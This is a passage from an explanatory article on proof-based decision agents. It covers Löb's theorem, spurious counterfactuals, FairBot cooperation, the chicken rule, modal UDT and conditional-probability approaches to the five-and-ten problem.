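- At line 6, a proof of Ψ(k) has to yield a proof of p(k). Each use of conditions 2 and 3 makes the proof longer. With a suitable g, the total stays below f(k) once k is large.
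- At line 10, Ψ(k) needs a proof of at most g(k) characters. A single general proof covers all large values of k, so its length is fixed. To apply it to one particular k, we only have to write out that number. The number of digits grows like the logarithm of k. A billion, for example, takes 30 binary digits.

The limit k therefore grows much faster than the proof that has to fit within it.

Critch assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function, write numbers compactly, and abbreviate long expressions. The theorem also depends on condition 3, specifically on how long a proof must be to show that a sentence has a proof of n characters. This length can grow at any rate with n, as long as f(k) grows faster than the length required when n is about the logarithm of k. This is what it means for f to grow "fast enough". Critch argued that the length should be roughly proportional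 to n in a well-designed system, because checking a proof mostly means comparing strings. Critch, Dennis and Russell later assumed that it is proportional.

In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues replaced that assumption with a theorem in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. For one specific proof system, PA with two extra symbols for the two acts in a game, they proved that the required proof length is at most a polynomial in n of degree 16. This guarantee is far weaker than a bound proportional to n, but it is sufficient because the argument uses condition 3 only on proofs whose length is some power of the logarithm of k, and the sixteenth power of such a length still grows more slowly than k. They also did not need abbreviations. The proof-checking program Lean verified the whole argument.

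So in principle, a length limit does not protect the agent. Whether it does in practice depends on where the threshold lies, and these theorems show only that a threshold exists. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays below k only after k passes about 10³². If the required proof lengths really grew that fast, no physical computer could search far enough for the theorem to apply. But degree 16 is an upper bound, and if the lengths are closer to Critch's estimate, the threshold could be much lower.

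### How the same theorem lets programs cooperate

A proof that makes itself true can also lead to a good result. The best-known example is about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Critch uses, the game looks like this (the first player's payoff comes first):

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
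| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. But each gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, and two copies would then get 2 each. But this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one program's code would make both defect.

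Barasz and colleagues study a more flexible program called FairBot. It searches for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as PA proves only true statements, because FairBot cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too.

FairBot cooperates with its copy, though this is harder to see. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and neither is instructed to go first, so it seems that both searches must fail and both programs will defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them either gave the wrong answer or reached the right one by an invalid argument. In later talks to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% predicted defection.

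The two programs cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Slepnev. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates. So □A → B.
2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
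4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems. Critch's bounded theorem extends the result to FairBots that search only up to a limit, provided the limit is large enough. Critch and colleagues point out that the order in which these agents examine proofs does not affect the argument, because each agent looks for a proof of only one sentence.

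FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could safely have had 3. To correct this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot. Before cooperating, it must also prove, in the stronger theory PA+1, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy, and defects against the program that cooperates with everyone.

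Löb's theorem can lead to mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Critch and colleagues consider a program called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent will defect. Although CUPOD, unlike FairBot, cooperates by default, two copies with a large enough limit on proof length each prove that the other will defect, so both defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each be consistent for a pair of programs like these, and the pair ends up with whichever outcome its members try to prove.

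FairBot's proof differs from the meliorizer's in an important way. FairBot acts on a plain statement about what its opponent will do, and the statement is true in the ordinary sense. The meliorizer acts on a conditional about an act that it then doesn't take. Critch and colleagues describe two more programs that bring out the difference, because both of them search for conditionals:

- CIMCIC searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If it finds one, it cooperates.
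- DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If it finds one, it defects.

When CIMCIC finds its proof, it makes the condition true. The conditional then implies that the opponent cooperates, so no opponent can exploit CIMCIC, and two copies of it cooperate. DIMCID instead makes the condition false when it finds its proof, so its conditional is true whatever the opponent does, just like the claim that declining costs 1,000.

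This problem is easy to miss. Critch and colleagues included DIMCID in an exercise they marked as easy, and their answer was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that answer wrong. With a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against every program, because a proof of its conditional would make the conditional true whatever the opponent does. This lowers its payoff against FairBot, which cooperates with programs it can prove will cooperate. FairBot finds no such proof about DIMCID, so both defect and get 1 each.

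## Can a proof-based agent be repaired?

The meliorizer accepts the self-destruction offer because it compares its act with one it does not take, proves that it will not take that other act, and interprets "if" so that this proof implies any payoff for the other act. Researchers have tried to remove each of these features, and also to do without Löb's theorem.

### Settling for an act that is good enough

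The satisficer avoids spurious comparisons by not comparing acts. Fallenstein takes the idea from a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which an agent performs an act only after proving that the act achieves some goal, such as a fixed level of utility.

| Design | What it proves before taking an act | Relies on a figure for an act it rejects? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | This act has the highest utility of all | Yes |
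| Meliorizer | This act has a higher utility than the fallback | Yes |
| Satisficer | This act reaches a fixed level of utility | No |

A satisficer that requires a utility of at least 0 will accept the self-destruction offer only if it finds a proof of "accept → U ≥ 0". But accepting gives −99, so acting on such a proof would mean that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the satisficer never accepts the offer.

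Fallenstein remarks that realistic agents can rarely find the best act, let alone prove that it is the best. The meliorizer is a natural design for such agents, and it has the same fault as an idealized maximizer.

The drawback of satisficing is that someone has to choose the level. A level of 0 works for the self-destruction offer. At −99, accepting is also good enough, so the agent takes whichever act it finds a proof for first. At 1, neither act is good enough and the agent is stuck.

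An agent can avoid a fixed level by proving lower bounds. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* describes an agent that looks for theorems of the form "act a implies a utility of at least u" and takes the act with the highest u. If its formal system is sound (proves only true sentences), the agent gets at least that u. In Newcomb's problem, a long enough search proves that taking one box yields at least $1,000,000. The agent must then receive at least that much, which it can do only by taking one box. This argument doesn't require a theorem about what would happen if the agent took both.

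Similarly, an agent that proves decline → U ≥ 0 will decline. But if the world is complicated and its search proves only decline → U ≥ −1,000, the agent accepts, because accepting guarantees −99.

### The chicken rule

Another repair keeps the comparison but prevents the agent from proving that it will avoid an act. Under the chicken rule, if the agent proves that it will not take an act, it must take that act at once. The rule is named after the game in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Vladimir Nesov worked it out in 2011, phrasing it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Slepnev published a model based on it later that year in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*.

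A halting oracle is an imaginary device that always answers correctly whether a given program will ever stop. Slepnev's agent asks it about programs that search for proofs. Such a program stops exactly when the proof exists, so the agent can find out whether PA proves a sentence without any limit on length. No real computer could do this. The agent runs as follows:

1. For each act in turn, it asks whether PA proves that the agent will not take it. If so, it takes that act immediately.
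2. For each act, it finds a utility u such that PA proves "this act implies U = u". If some act has no such u, it gives up.
3. It takes the act with the highest u.

Suppose the agent considers accepting first, and let A be the sentence "the agent accepts". We can show that PA does not prove ¬A:

1. If PA proves ¬A, the agent accepts. So □¬A → A, and PA can prove this from the agent's code.
2. By the first two provability conditions, □□¬A → □A.
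3. By the third condition, □¬A → □□¬A.
4. So □¬A → □A. If PA proved ¬A, it would also prove A and would be inconsistent.

The second act needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA is sound. Let D be "the agent declines", and suppose PA proves ¬D. The agent then declines, unless step 1 has already made it accept. PA cannot exclude this exception, because it cannot prove its own consistency. It can prove only that either the agent declines or PA is inconsistent. Since PA also proves ¬D, it proves that PA is inconsistent. This is impossible if PA is sound, but consistency alone does not rule it out. Slepnev originally wrote that the agent's theory would be inconsistent, and changed the word to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the difference.

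The difference can matter, for example, when an agent reasons in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory is consistent if PA is, but it proves its own inconsistency. It therefore proves that the chicken rule makes the agent take the first act on its list, and so not the second. The agent finds no proof that it will avoid the first act but does find one that it will avoid the second. The chicken rule then makes it take the second act whatever the payoffs are, even if that act is accepting, which destroys the agent.

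If the theory is sound, the rule also prevents false figures. PA proves decline → U = 0 directly from the code of world(). Suppose it also proved decline → U = −1,000. U cannot have both values, so PA would prove that the agent does not decline. But we have just seen that PA does not prove this. So the only figures the agent can find are −99 for accepting and 0 for declining, and it declines. Unlike Slepnev's 2010 agent, it doesn't have to find every proof within some limit, and it doesn't matter which proof of a figure comes first.

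The rule breaks the Löbian argument at the step from "S has a proof" to "S is true", where S is the comparison that gives −1,000 for declining. A proof of S would lead to a proof that the agent does not decline. The rule would then make the agent decline, so S would be false.

One can also define the agent without an oracle, by a formula of arithmetic that mentions provability, using the diagonal lemma for the self-reference. One such agent chooses between C and D. If PA proves that the agent will take one of them, the agent takes the other. Otherwise it takes C if PA proves that C has the higher payoff, and D if not. This is a meliorizer with the chicken rule added. If PA+1 is consistent, the agent takes C in a simple problem with fixed payoffs exactly when C has the higher payoff, and it cooperates with itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

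### Is there a gentler version of the rule?

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds it unappealing that the chicken rule has the agent sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Benson-Tilsen therefore examines agents without an explicit chicken rule. For each act, such an agent goes through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the act implies.

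The order turns out to be decisive. Suppose that the list for accepting begins with −99 and the list for declining begins with −1,000:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not decline, then it also proves every figure for declining. The agent records the first on the list, −1,000.
2. It records −99 for accepting, so it accepts.
3. So if PA proves that the agent will not decline, the agent does not decline.

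By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent will not decline, and the agent accepts.

If both lists begin with the highest possible utility, a proof that the agent will not decline would make it record the maximum for declining, and likewise for accepting. The agent would then take an act that PA had proved it would avoid. If PA is sound, this never happens, so the agent finds only the correct utilities. Starting at the top therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best act for every possible set of payoffs. The theorem covers only this class of agents, which have a halting oracle and operate in worlds where PA can prove the true result of each act.

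### What the rule costs

Step 2 of Slepnev's agent needs a provable payoff for every act, and even a small change to another player can make one unavailable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two chicken-playing agents might differ only in the order of step 1, with the first checking defecting first and the second checking cooperating first. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so whatever it proves must also hold in the hypothetical case where it is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, so the first agent defects and gets 3, while the second cooperates and gets 0. PA could therefore prove no payoff except 3 for the first agent's defecting, and none except 0 for the second agent's cooperating.

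If the first agent had a payoff figure for both acts, it would defect, because its figure for defecting would be 3 and cooperating yields at most 2. The figure of 3 would then have to be correct, so the second agent would have to cooperate. But the second agent won't cooperate for a figure of 0 when defecting yields at least 1. So the first agent lacks a figure for at least one act and gives up. Two agents with the same order would have cooperated.

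The rule can also give an agent the wrong idea of an act it rejects. Suppose that the $5 bill is always worth $5, and that the $10 bill is worth $10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it, in which case the bill is worthless. PA proves no such thing about a chicken-playing agent, so the $10 bill is good. But the agent takes the $5. Let T be the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, then PA has proved that it won't":

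1. Suppose that T has a proof. Then PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 0.
2. If the agent takes the $10 because of the chicken rule, PA has proved that it won't, so T is true.
3. If it takes the $10 for any other reason, it has found a figure for the $10 above 0. Together with the figure of 0, this gives a proof that the agent won't take the $10, so T is true again.
4. So □T → T, and by Löb's theorem PA proves T.

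The agent therefore values the $10 at 0. Its theorem is true, and the chicken rule has worked as intended, but the agent has evaluated the $10 only in the hypothetical case where the rule applies. A program that always took the $10 would have done better. The same weakness appears in Troll Bridge, a problem in which a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it for a bad reason.

*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* raises another objection to the chicken rule. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose and never pictures any other number. From scans of its brain, the agent might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. If it chose the 10, it would picture a 10, which contradicts this, so choosing the 10 implies any utility. The post argues that the chicken rule cannot prevent this because the agent has proved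 something only about a mental image, not about its action. A perfect predictor could play the same role as the image.

This objection fails for Slepnev's agent. If there are proofs that the agent will not picture a 10 and that choosing the 10 involves picturing one, then there is also a proof that it will not choose the 10. The oracle detects any such proof, however indirect, so the rule applies. The objection is stronger against an agent with a limited search, which might find and use the first two proofs before deriving what they imply. Letting step 1 search for longer proofs than step 2 would reduce this risk. The post's broader complaint is harder to answer. It calls the rule a "hack" because the rule excludes one kind of contradiction without defining what would happen if the agent acted differently. The case of the agent that refuses the good $10 bill supports this complaint.

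### When such an agent gets the best result

Modal updateless decision theory, or modal UDT, is a proof-based agent written in provability logic that also starts from the top. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and looks for an act that provably leads to the best one. If it finds such an act, it takes it. Otherwise it moves on to the second-best outcome, and so on, so it is in effect a satisficer that lowers its threshold step by step. If it finds no such act for any outcome, it takes a default act.

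*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves that this agent does at least as well as any rival agent written in the same logic, on two conditions:

- The problem is provably extensional. This means that one can prove that the outcome depends only on which act the agent takes, and not on how it chose the act.
- The agent's theory is sound and strong enough to prove which act the rival takes and which outcome the rival gets.

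To prove this, suppose the rival takes act i and gets outcome j. The agent's theory proves that this happens, and by the first condition it also proves "if I take act i, I get outcome j". The search therefore stops at this theorem unless it has already stopped at one that is at least as good. Since the theory is sound, the agent gets the outcome it has proved.

The second condition is necessary because PA alone is sometimes too weak. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that pays 5 for act 2. For act 1, it pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 gives 10, and otherwise takes act 2. PA is consistent, so act 1 would pay 10, but PA proves that it pays 0:

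1. If the agent takes act 1, then PA has proved that act 1 gives 10, which would require PA to be consistent.
2. PA can also verify that the agent takes act 1. So it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, and act 1 pays 0.

An agent that uses PA+1 proves directly that act 1 gives 10, and takes it. In general, one can add a statement that PA does not prove a contradiction, does not prove that it proves one, and so on for n levels. If n is large enough for the problem, this works without tailoring an axiom to each rival. The theorem gives a suitable n for each problem, but not one n for all problems. According to a comment under the optimality post, the result should also hold for a version of modal UDT with the chicken rule.

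The same example counts against another repair, which is to trust a conditional if its proof is short compared with any proof that its condition is false. A reader had suggested something similar under Slepnev's halting-oracle post, and Slepnev replied that one could defeat it by rigging the formal system to make some proofs longer. The example works without rigging, because the false-seeming conditional "act 1 gives 0" has a three-step proof, while PA has no proof that the agent avoids act 1.

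The condition that the problem be extensional excludes many problems with predictors. For example, one world may give a prize if PA proves that the agent takes act a, and another may give a prize if PA proves that it does not. A program that always does the same thing can easily win either prize alone, but no agent written in this logic wins both. Its choices depend only on what is provable, so if PA were inconsistent and proved everything, the agent would act the same way in both worlds. PA can prove this. If PA also proved that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, it would prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

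### Cutting the choice off from its causes

One can also change what "if" means instead of preventing certain proofs. Yudkowsky does this in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, where he answers Drescher's argument by cutting the link between the agent's output and whatever produced it. His answer is part of timeless decision theory, in which an agent supposes, for each act, that its own computation returns that act, and then takes the act with the highest expected utility under that supposition.

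For the self-destruction offer, setting the result to "accept" gives −99 and setting it to "decline" gives 0. Even if the agent knows that its code leads it to decline, it can suppose that it accepts without contradiction, because it has removed the link between its code and its choice. This blocks both Drescher's argument and the spurious proof.

Causal decision theory makes a similar cut, but at the physical act. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical programs. If the other program cooperates with a fixed probability p, cooperating yields 2p and defecting yields 2p + 1. Causal decision theory therefore recommends defecting, even though the two programs must act alike and would each get 2 by cooperating. Yudkowsky cuts at the abstract computation instead, so everything that depends on that computation changes together, including the other program's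 act and, in Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast.

Yudkowsky uses an example of two calculators to argue for treating a computation as a cause. A factory on Earth sets both to compute 123 × 456, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You could inspect every part of them before they leave and still not know what they will show. But when the one on Venus shows 56,088, you know what the one on Mars will show. In the standard theory of causal graphs, two events that do not cause each other can be correlated only through a common cause that you have not observed. Here, the physical causes are all known, so the remaining common cause is the result of the multiplication.

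It is hard to find the places where the world depends on the computation. Yudkowsky admits that discovering an unknown causal structure is extremely hard, and that known methods work only for small graphs. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even the agent's own act is not a basic part of the world, since it arises from many transistors. A model that leaves out the transistors may miss, for instance, that some choices need so much computation that the machine overheats. Slepnev raised the same difficulty for programs. Nobody had a general method for separating the world from the agent, given the code of a world and of an agent inside it.

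The assumption itself also remains a problem. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* objects that if a computation returns a, assuming that it returns b is still inconsistent. Surgery limits what the agent infers from the assumption but does not explain what the assumption means. *Cheating Death in Damascus* develops functional decision theory, a successor to Yudkowsky's theory, and acknowledges that a full version of it would need an account of what follows from logically impossible assumptions.

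Simpler versions avoid these questions but lose some of the theory's advantages. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* argues that an agent should not infer the utility of an act from the fact that it chose the act. A commenter agreed that this proposal solves the five-and-ten problem, but called it "basically CDT" (causal decision theory). It might fail on the problems that people designed proof-based agents to solve, such as those in which someone simulates the agent. The proposal's author replied that it was meant only for very simple decisions.

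*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes that the agent reason about modified copies of itself. The agent numbers its decisions and, for each act available at a given decision, imagines a copy that takes that act there but otherwise behaves as the agent does. It then looks for a proof that one of these copies does best. In the self-destruction offer, the copy that declines gets 0 and the copy that accepts gets −99, so the agent declines. No condition is false, because each copy actually takes its assigned act.

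A commenter objected that this brings back a "cartesian barrier" between the agent's decision process and everything else. The barrier matters when other parts of the world contain the original program. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the original code, the agent takes both boxes, for the same reason that an agent relying on simple substitution does. Benson-Tilsen makes a related argument against replacing the agent with other programs, even where this would work, because the purpose of studying proof-based agents is to understand how an agent could recognize copies of itself by reasoning.

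### Weakening the logic

The remaining option is to give up one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies this approach to logics of knowledge and belief, where □S means "the agent believes S" instead of "S has a proof". The theorem then assumes that the agent can handle self-referring sentences and that its beliefs satisfy the three provability conditions.

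Many standard logics of belief satisfy all three and also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. These assumptions conflict once the logics include self-referring sentences. The agent believes that it believes no contradiction, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, it is true". By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach replaces the third condition, positive introspection, with a weaker one. Positive introspection requires an agent that believes S to also believe that it believes S. The replacement requires only that, if an agent believes S, its beliefs do not rule out that it knows S. An alternative, still weaker version requires only that its knowledge not rule this out.

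A small example shows that Löb's theorem no longer holds for belief. Suppose an agent considers exactly one situation possible. In that situation, p is false and the agent considers only that same situation possible, so it does not believe p there. "If I believe p, then p" is therefore true in that situation, so the agent believes it. But the agent does not believe p, because p is false in the only situation it considers possible. The eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem fails at line 5, which goes from □Ψ to □□Ψ.

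After this change, the agent can no longer conclude in general that it holds the beliefs it holds. The change also leaves a problem with knowledge. Ahrenbach keeps the principles that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows every theorem of the logic. Now take a sentence K that is equivalent to "the agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, K would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know K. Since this is equivalent to K, we have proved K, so the agent knows K after all. The derivation of this contradiction, which philosophers call the paradox of the knower, does not use positive introspection. Avoiding it would require restricting self-reference or giving up one of the two principles about knowledge.

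This change is not available for a proof-based agent. The third condition holds because PA can check its own proofs, so choosing different axioms for belief does not remove it. A designer would have to replace proof with some other standard for accepting a sentence, and would also need a new rule for choosing acts, which Ahrenbach does not provide. The usual proof that two FairBots cooperate also fails without Löb's theorem, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate. The weaker logic also leaves material implication unchanged, so an agent that believes, for whatever reason, that it will not accept the self-destruction offer can still conclude that accepting would give it a billion.

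## What changes when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs?

Spurious proofs work because a material implication is true whenever the agent does not take the act in question. The main reason to expect probabilities to help is that a probabilistic agent can instead compare acts by conditional probability, which leaves out the cases where the agent does not take the act.

### Conditional expected utility

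The probability of B given A, or P(B | A), is the share of A's probability that belongs to cases where B is true as well:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided that P(A) is not 0.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives the example of picking a ball at random when 70% of the balls are red and 60% of the red ones have a black spot. The chance of picking a red ball with a spot is 60% of 70%, or 42%. Dividing 42% by 70% gives 60%, the probability that the ball has a spot given that it is red.

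As a formula, the conditional expected utility by which evidential decision theory rates an act a is:

EU(a) = the sum, over all utilities u, of u × P(U = u | a).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* names the philosopher Richard Jeffrey as a supporter of this theory.

Suppose an agent understands the self-destruction offer and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will accept:

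| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts and U = −99 | 0.01 |
| The agent declines and U = 0 | 0.99 |
| Anything else | 0 |

Given that the agent accepts, the probability of a utility of −99 is 0.01 / 0.01, or 1. The conditional expected utility is therefore −99 for accepting and 0 for declining, so the agent declines.

### Why an unlikely act no longer looks good

The material implication "accept → U = 1,000" has a probability of 0.99, because it is false only if the agent accepts and gets something other than 1,000, which has a probability of 0.01. But the probability of U = 1,000 given that the agent accepts is 0 / 0.01, or 0, so the agent can be almost certain of the implication and still value accepting at −99.

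The probability of "A → B" exceeds P(B | A) by (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B | A)). The gap is largest when A is unlikely and B is unlikely given A. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sue has a 90% chance of getting no job offer, a 9% chance of getting one and accepting it, and a 1% chance of getting one and turning it down. "If Sue gets an offer, she will turn it down" has a probability of 91% as a material implication, but the conditional probability, which is closer to what people mean by "if", is only 10%.

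This blocks Armstrong's argument, in which the agent goes from "I will not accept" to "if I accept, the utility is a billion". The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out which inferences are valid when a conditional's strength is its conditional probability. On his definition, the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' improbabilities. Inferring B from "A" and "if A, then B" meets this condition, but inferring "if A, then B" from "not A" does not. In the self-destruction offer, the premise "I will not accept" has a probability of 0.99, while the conclusion has a probability of 0.

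A step in the spurious proof against declining also fails when the agent uses probabilities. The meliorizer does not decline, and that alone makes "decline → U = −1,000" true. A probabilistic agent that is 99% sure it will accept can't conclude from that confidence that declining would probably give −1,000.

If the agent is certain of the payoffs, even a tiny probability of taking an act is enough to determine that act's conditional expected utility. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to "decline → U = 0". Then declining and getting anything else has probability 0, so as long as declining has some probability, its conditional expected utility is exactly 0. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (EDT stands for evidential decision theory) makes the same point about choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. An agent that takes the $5 with probability 1 may assign a meaningless value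 to the $10, but its values become exactly correct once it gives taking the $10 any positive probability.

Merely attaching numbers to implications does not have this effect. The comment that first adapted Slepnev's agent to probabilities adds up the probabilities of different utilities for the same act, on the grounds that these utilities exclude one another, but two material implications with the same condition can both be true. In the example above, "accept → U = −99" has a probability of 1 and "accept → U = 1,000" has a probability of 0.99, which add up to 1.99.

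Another commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* proposed a method for worlds that are too complicated for the usual proofs. The agent would look for proofs of "X and agent()==A implies world()==U", where X is an unproved assumption, and give more weight to shorter assumptions. Slepnev pointed out that X could be "false", which is very short and implies any utility.

The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that, except in trivial cases with very few possibilities, no definition of "if" makes the probability of the sentence "if A, then B" always equal the conditional probability of B given A. A conditional probability compares the probabilities of two sentences and is not the probability that a third is true. Outside the trivial cases, then, the proof-based agent can't be repaired by giving it an "if" that matches conditional probability.

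### Acts with a probability of zero, or close to it

If P(A) is 0, the formula for P(B | A) divides zero by zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this happens easily in a deterministic world, where a sufficiently accurate description assigns probability zero to every act the agent does not take. The agent then cannot assign a value to those acts or compare them with the one it takes.

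The agent's choice then depends on how its program handles the missing value. Suppose an agent is certain it will accept the self-destruction offer, and its program fills in −1,000 for declining. It compares −99 for accepting with −1,000 for declining and accepts, so its certainty was correct. If it had been certain of declining and had filled in a low value for accepting, it would have declined, and that certainty would also have been correct.

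*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) avoids the problem of conditioning on an act with probability zero by considering only reasoners with "imperfect knowledge", who give every possible choice a probability above zero. This restriction matches how people use "if" in ordinary speech. Someone who is sure that Ann is in Paris has no use for "if Ann is not in Paris", but can still ask what would have happened if Ann had not been in Paris. Conditional probability is designed for the first kind of "if", but an agent that rejects an act needs the second kind to work out what would have happened if it had taken that act.

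A positive act probability makes the value defined, but not necessarily right. Suppose that the agent is almost certain of the offer's terms, and gives a probability of only one in a million to declining and getting something other than 0. If declining has a probability of one half, this doubt hardly matters, because given that the agent declines, the chance of some other result is two in a million. But if declining itself has a probability of one in a million, the doubt can take up all of it:

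| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The agent accepts and U = −99 | 0.999999 |
| The agent declines and U = −1,000 | 0.000001 |
| The agent declines and U = 0 | 0 |

The conditional expected utility of declining is now −1,000, so the agent accepts. Yet it assigns probability 0.999999 to the correct implication "decline → U = 0". Replacing the −1,000 with a million, or any other number, could change what the agent does, but it would change none of the agent's beliefs by more than one part in a million.

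### True beliefs that lead to the wrong act

The malicious adviser who misled the probabilistic version of Slepnev's agent was an "evil probability function" in the original comment. It gives a probability of 99% to "act 1 → U = 1" and to "act 2 → U = 5", so the agent takes act 2 for 5 and misses the 1,000 that act 1 would have paid. (The function must also keep the remaining 1% away from the 1,000. A 1% chance of 1,000 is worth 10, which would be enough to make act 1 look better.)

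The commenter had once thought that one could test probability functions by how much probability they give to false statements, and this function passes that test. Slepnev replied that such a function can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. Slepnev's proof-based agent can prove only one figure for each act, so if it has proved that act 1 gives 1,000, it can't also prove that act 1 gives 1. But statements that assign different figures to a rejected act can all be true.

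The example uses material implications, so one might expect conditional probability to fix it. It does not. Here are three probability functions, each of which obeys the ordinary rules of probability:

| | Evil | Good but surprised | Good and accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of act 1 and U = 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability of act 1 and U = 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Probability of act 2 and U = 5 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
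| Expected utility given act 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected utility given act 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| What the agent does and gets | Act 2, for 5 | Act 1, for 1,000 | Act 1, for 1,000 |
| Probability it gave to this result | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The first agent gets 5 and the third gets 1,000, but each assigned probability 0.999 to what happened. The second agent has the right payoffs and chooses well, yet it scores much worse than the evil function because it did not expect to take act 1. So accuracy about true sentences does not guarantee good counterfactuals, partly because the agent's choice affects which sentences are true.

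One partial defense is to require the probability function to give probability 1 to the theorem "act 1 → U = 1,000", which PA can prove because the world's code here is so simple. This rules out the evil function, and any positive probability for act 1 then gives that act the right value. But the defense works only when the agent can prove the payoffs, and people use probabilities largely for problems in which it cannot. In those problems, the value of an unlikely act must come from another source, such as experience, and an agent gets no direct experience of acts it never takes.

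### Probabilities for mathematical facts

Ordinary probability theory does not allow the small act probabilities in these examples if the agent knows its own code. The theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, including what a deterministic program outputs. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an ideal Bayesian agent (one whose beliefs follow the rules of probability) should know which act it will take if it knows its source code. It then assigns a probability of 0 to every other act.

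To avoid this, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical facts that it has not yet worked out. A person can know how to compute the billionth digit of pi and still assign a probability of one half to the digit being even. Similarly, Soares and Fallenstein note that a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source code without knowing what the program outputs. While the agent is still deciding, it can be uncertain in the same way about whether "agent() returns accept" is true. Some philosophers, however, deny that an agent should have probabilities for its own choices.

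Choosing these probabilities is hard. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* starts from a method by Fallenstein and Paul Christiano that builds up a theory by going through all possible axioms. The method skips an axiom if the theory already proves or disproves it, and otherwise chooses at random between adding the axiom and adding its negation. Once the theory includes PA, this gives a probability of 1 to everything PA proves, including the digit of pi and the agent's act. The workshop participants therefore tried excluding only theories with a short proof of a contradiction. But sometimes adding an axiom and adding its negation both lead to a short contradiction, so the method can add neither.

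A later idea from the workshop defines conditional probabilities directly from proofs:

1. Generate random proofs in PA, with a probability that depends on their length, and discard the invalid ones.
2. For a given act, keep the proofs that end in "the agent takes this act → U = u", for any u.
3. The probability of a utility given the act is the chance that a random proof from this group ends in that utility.

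A proof-based agent can assign a value even to acts it does not take, because false statements have provable implications too. If PA is consistent, all proofs about the act it does take give the same utility. For an act it rejects, the agent may find either a natural proof or a spurious one that starts by deducing what the agent does.

The result depends on the lengths of the proofs. Suppose each extra character halves a proof's probability, and there are only two proofs about declining, a natural one that it yields 0 and a spurious one that it yields −1,000. If the natural proof is 20 characters shorter, the −1,000 has a probability of about one in a million. If the world is so complicated that the natural proof is 20 characters longer, the −1,000 has nearly all the probability, and the agent accepts the offer. So this method fills in the missing values, but in a complicated world they can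 be the same false figures that mislead a proof-based agent.

### Adding a small chance of every act

A simpler way to keep the probability of every act above zero is to appeal to imperfect hardware. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* defends its assumption by arguing that even someone who has carefully inspected a decision-maker can't be sure it won't change slightly before it chooses.

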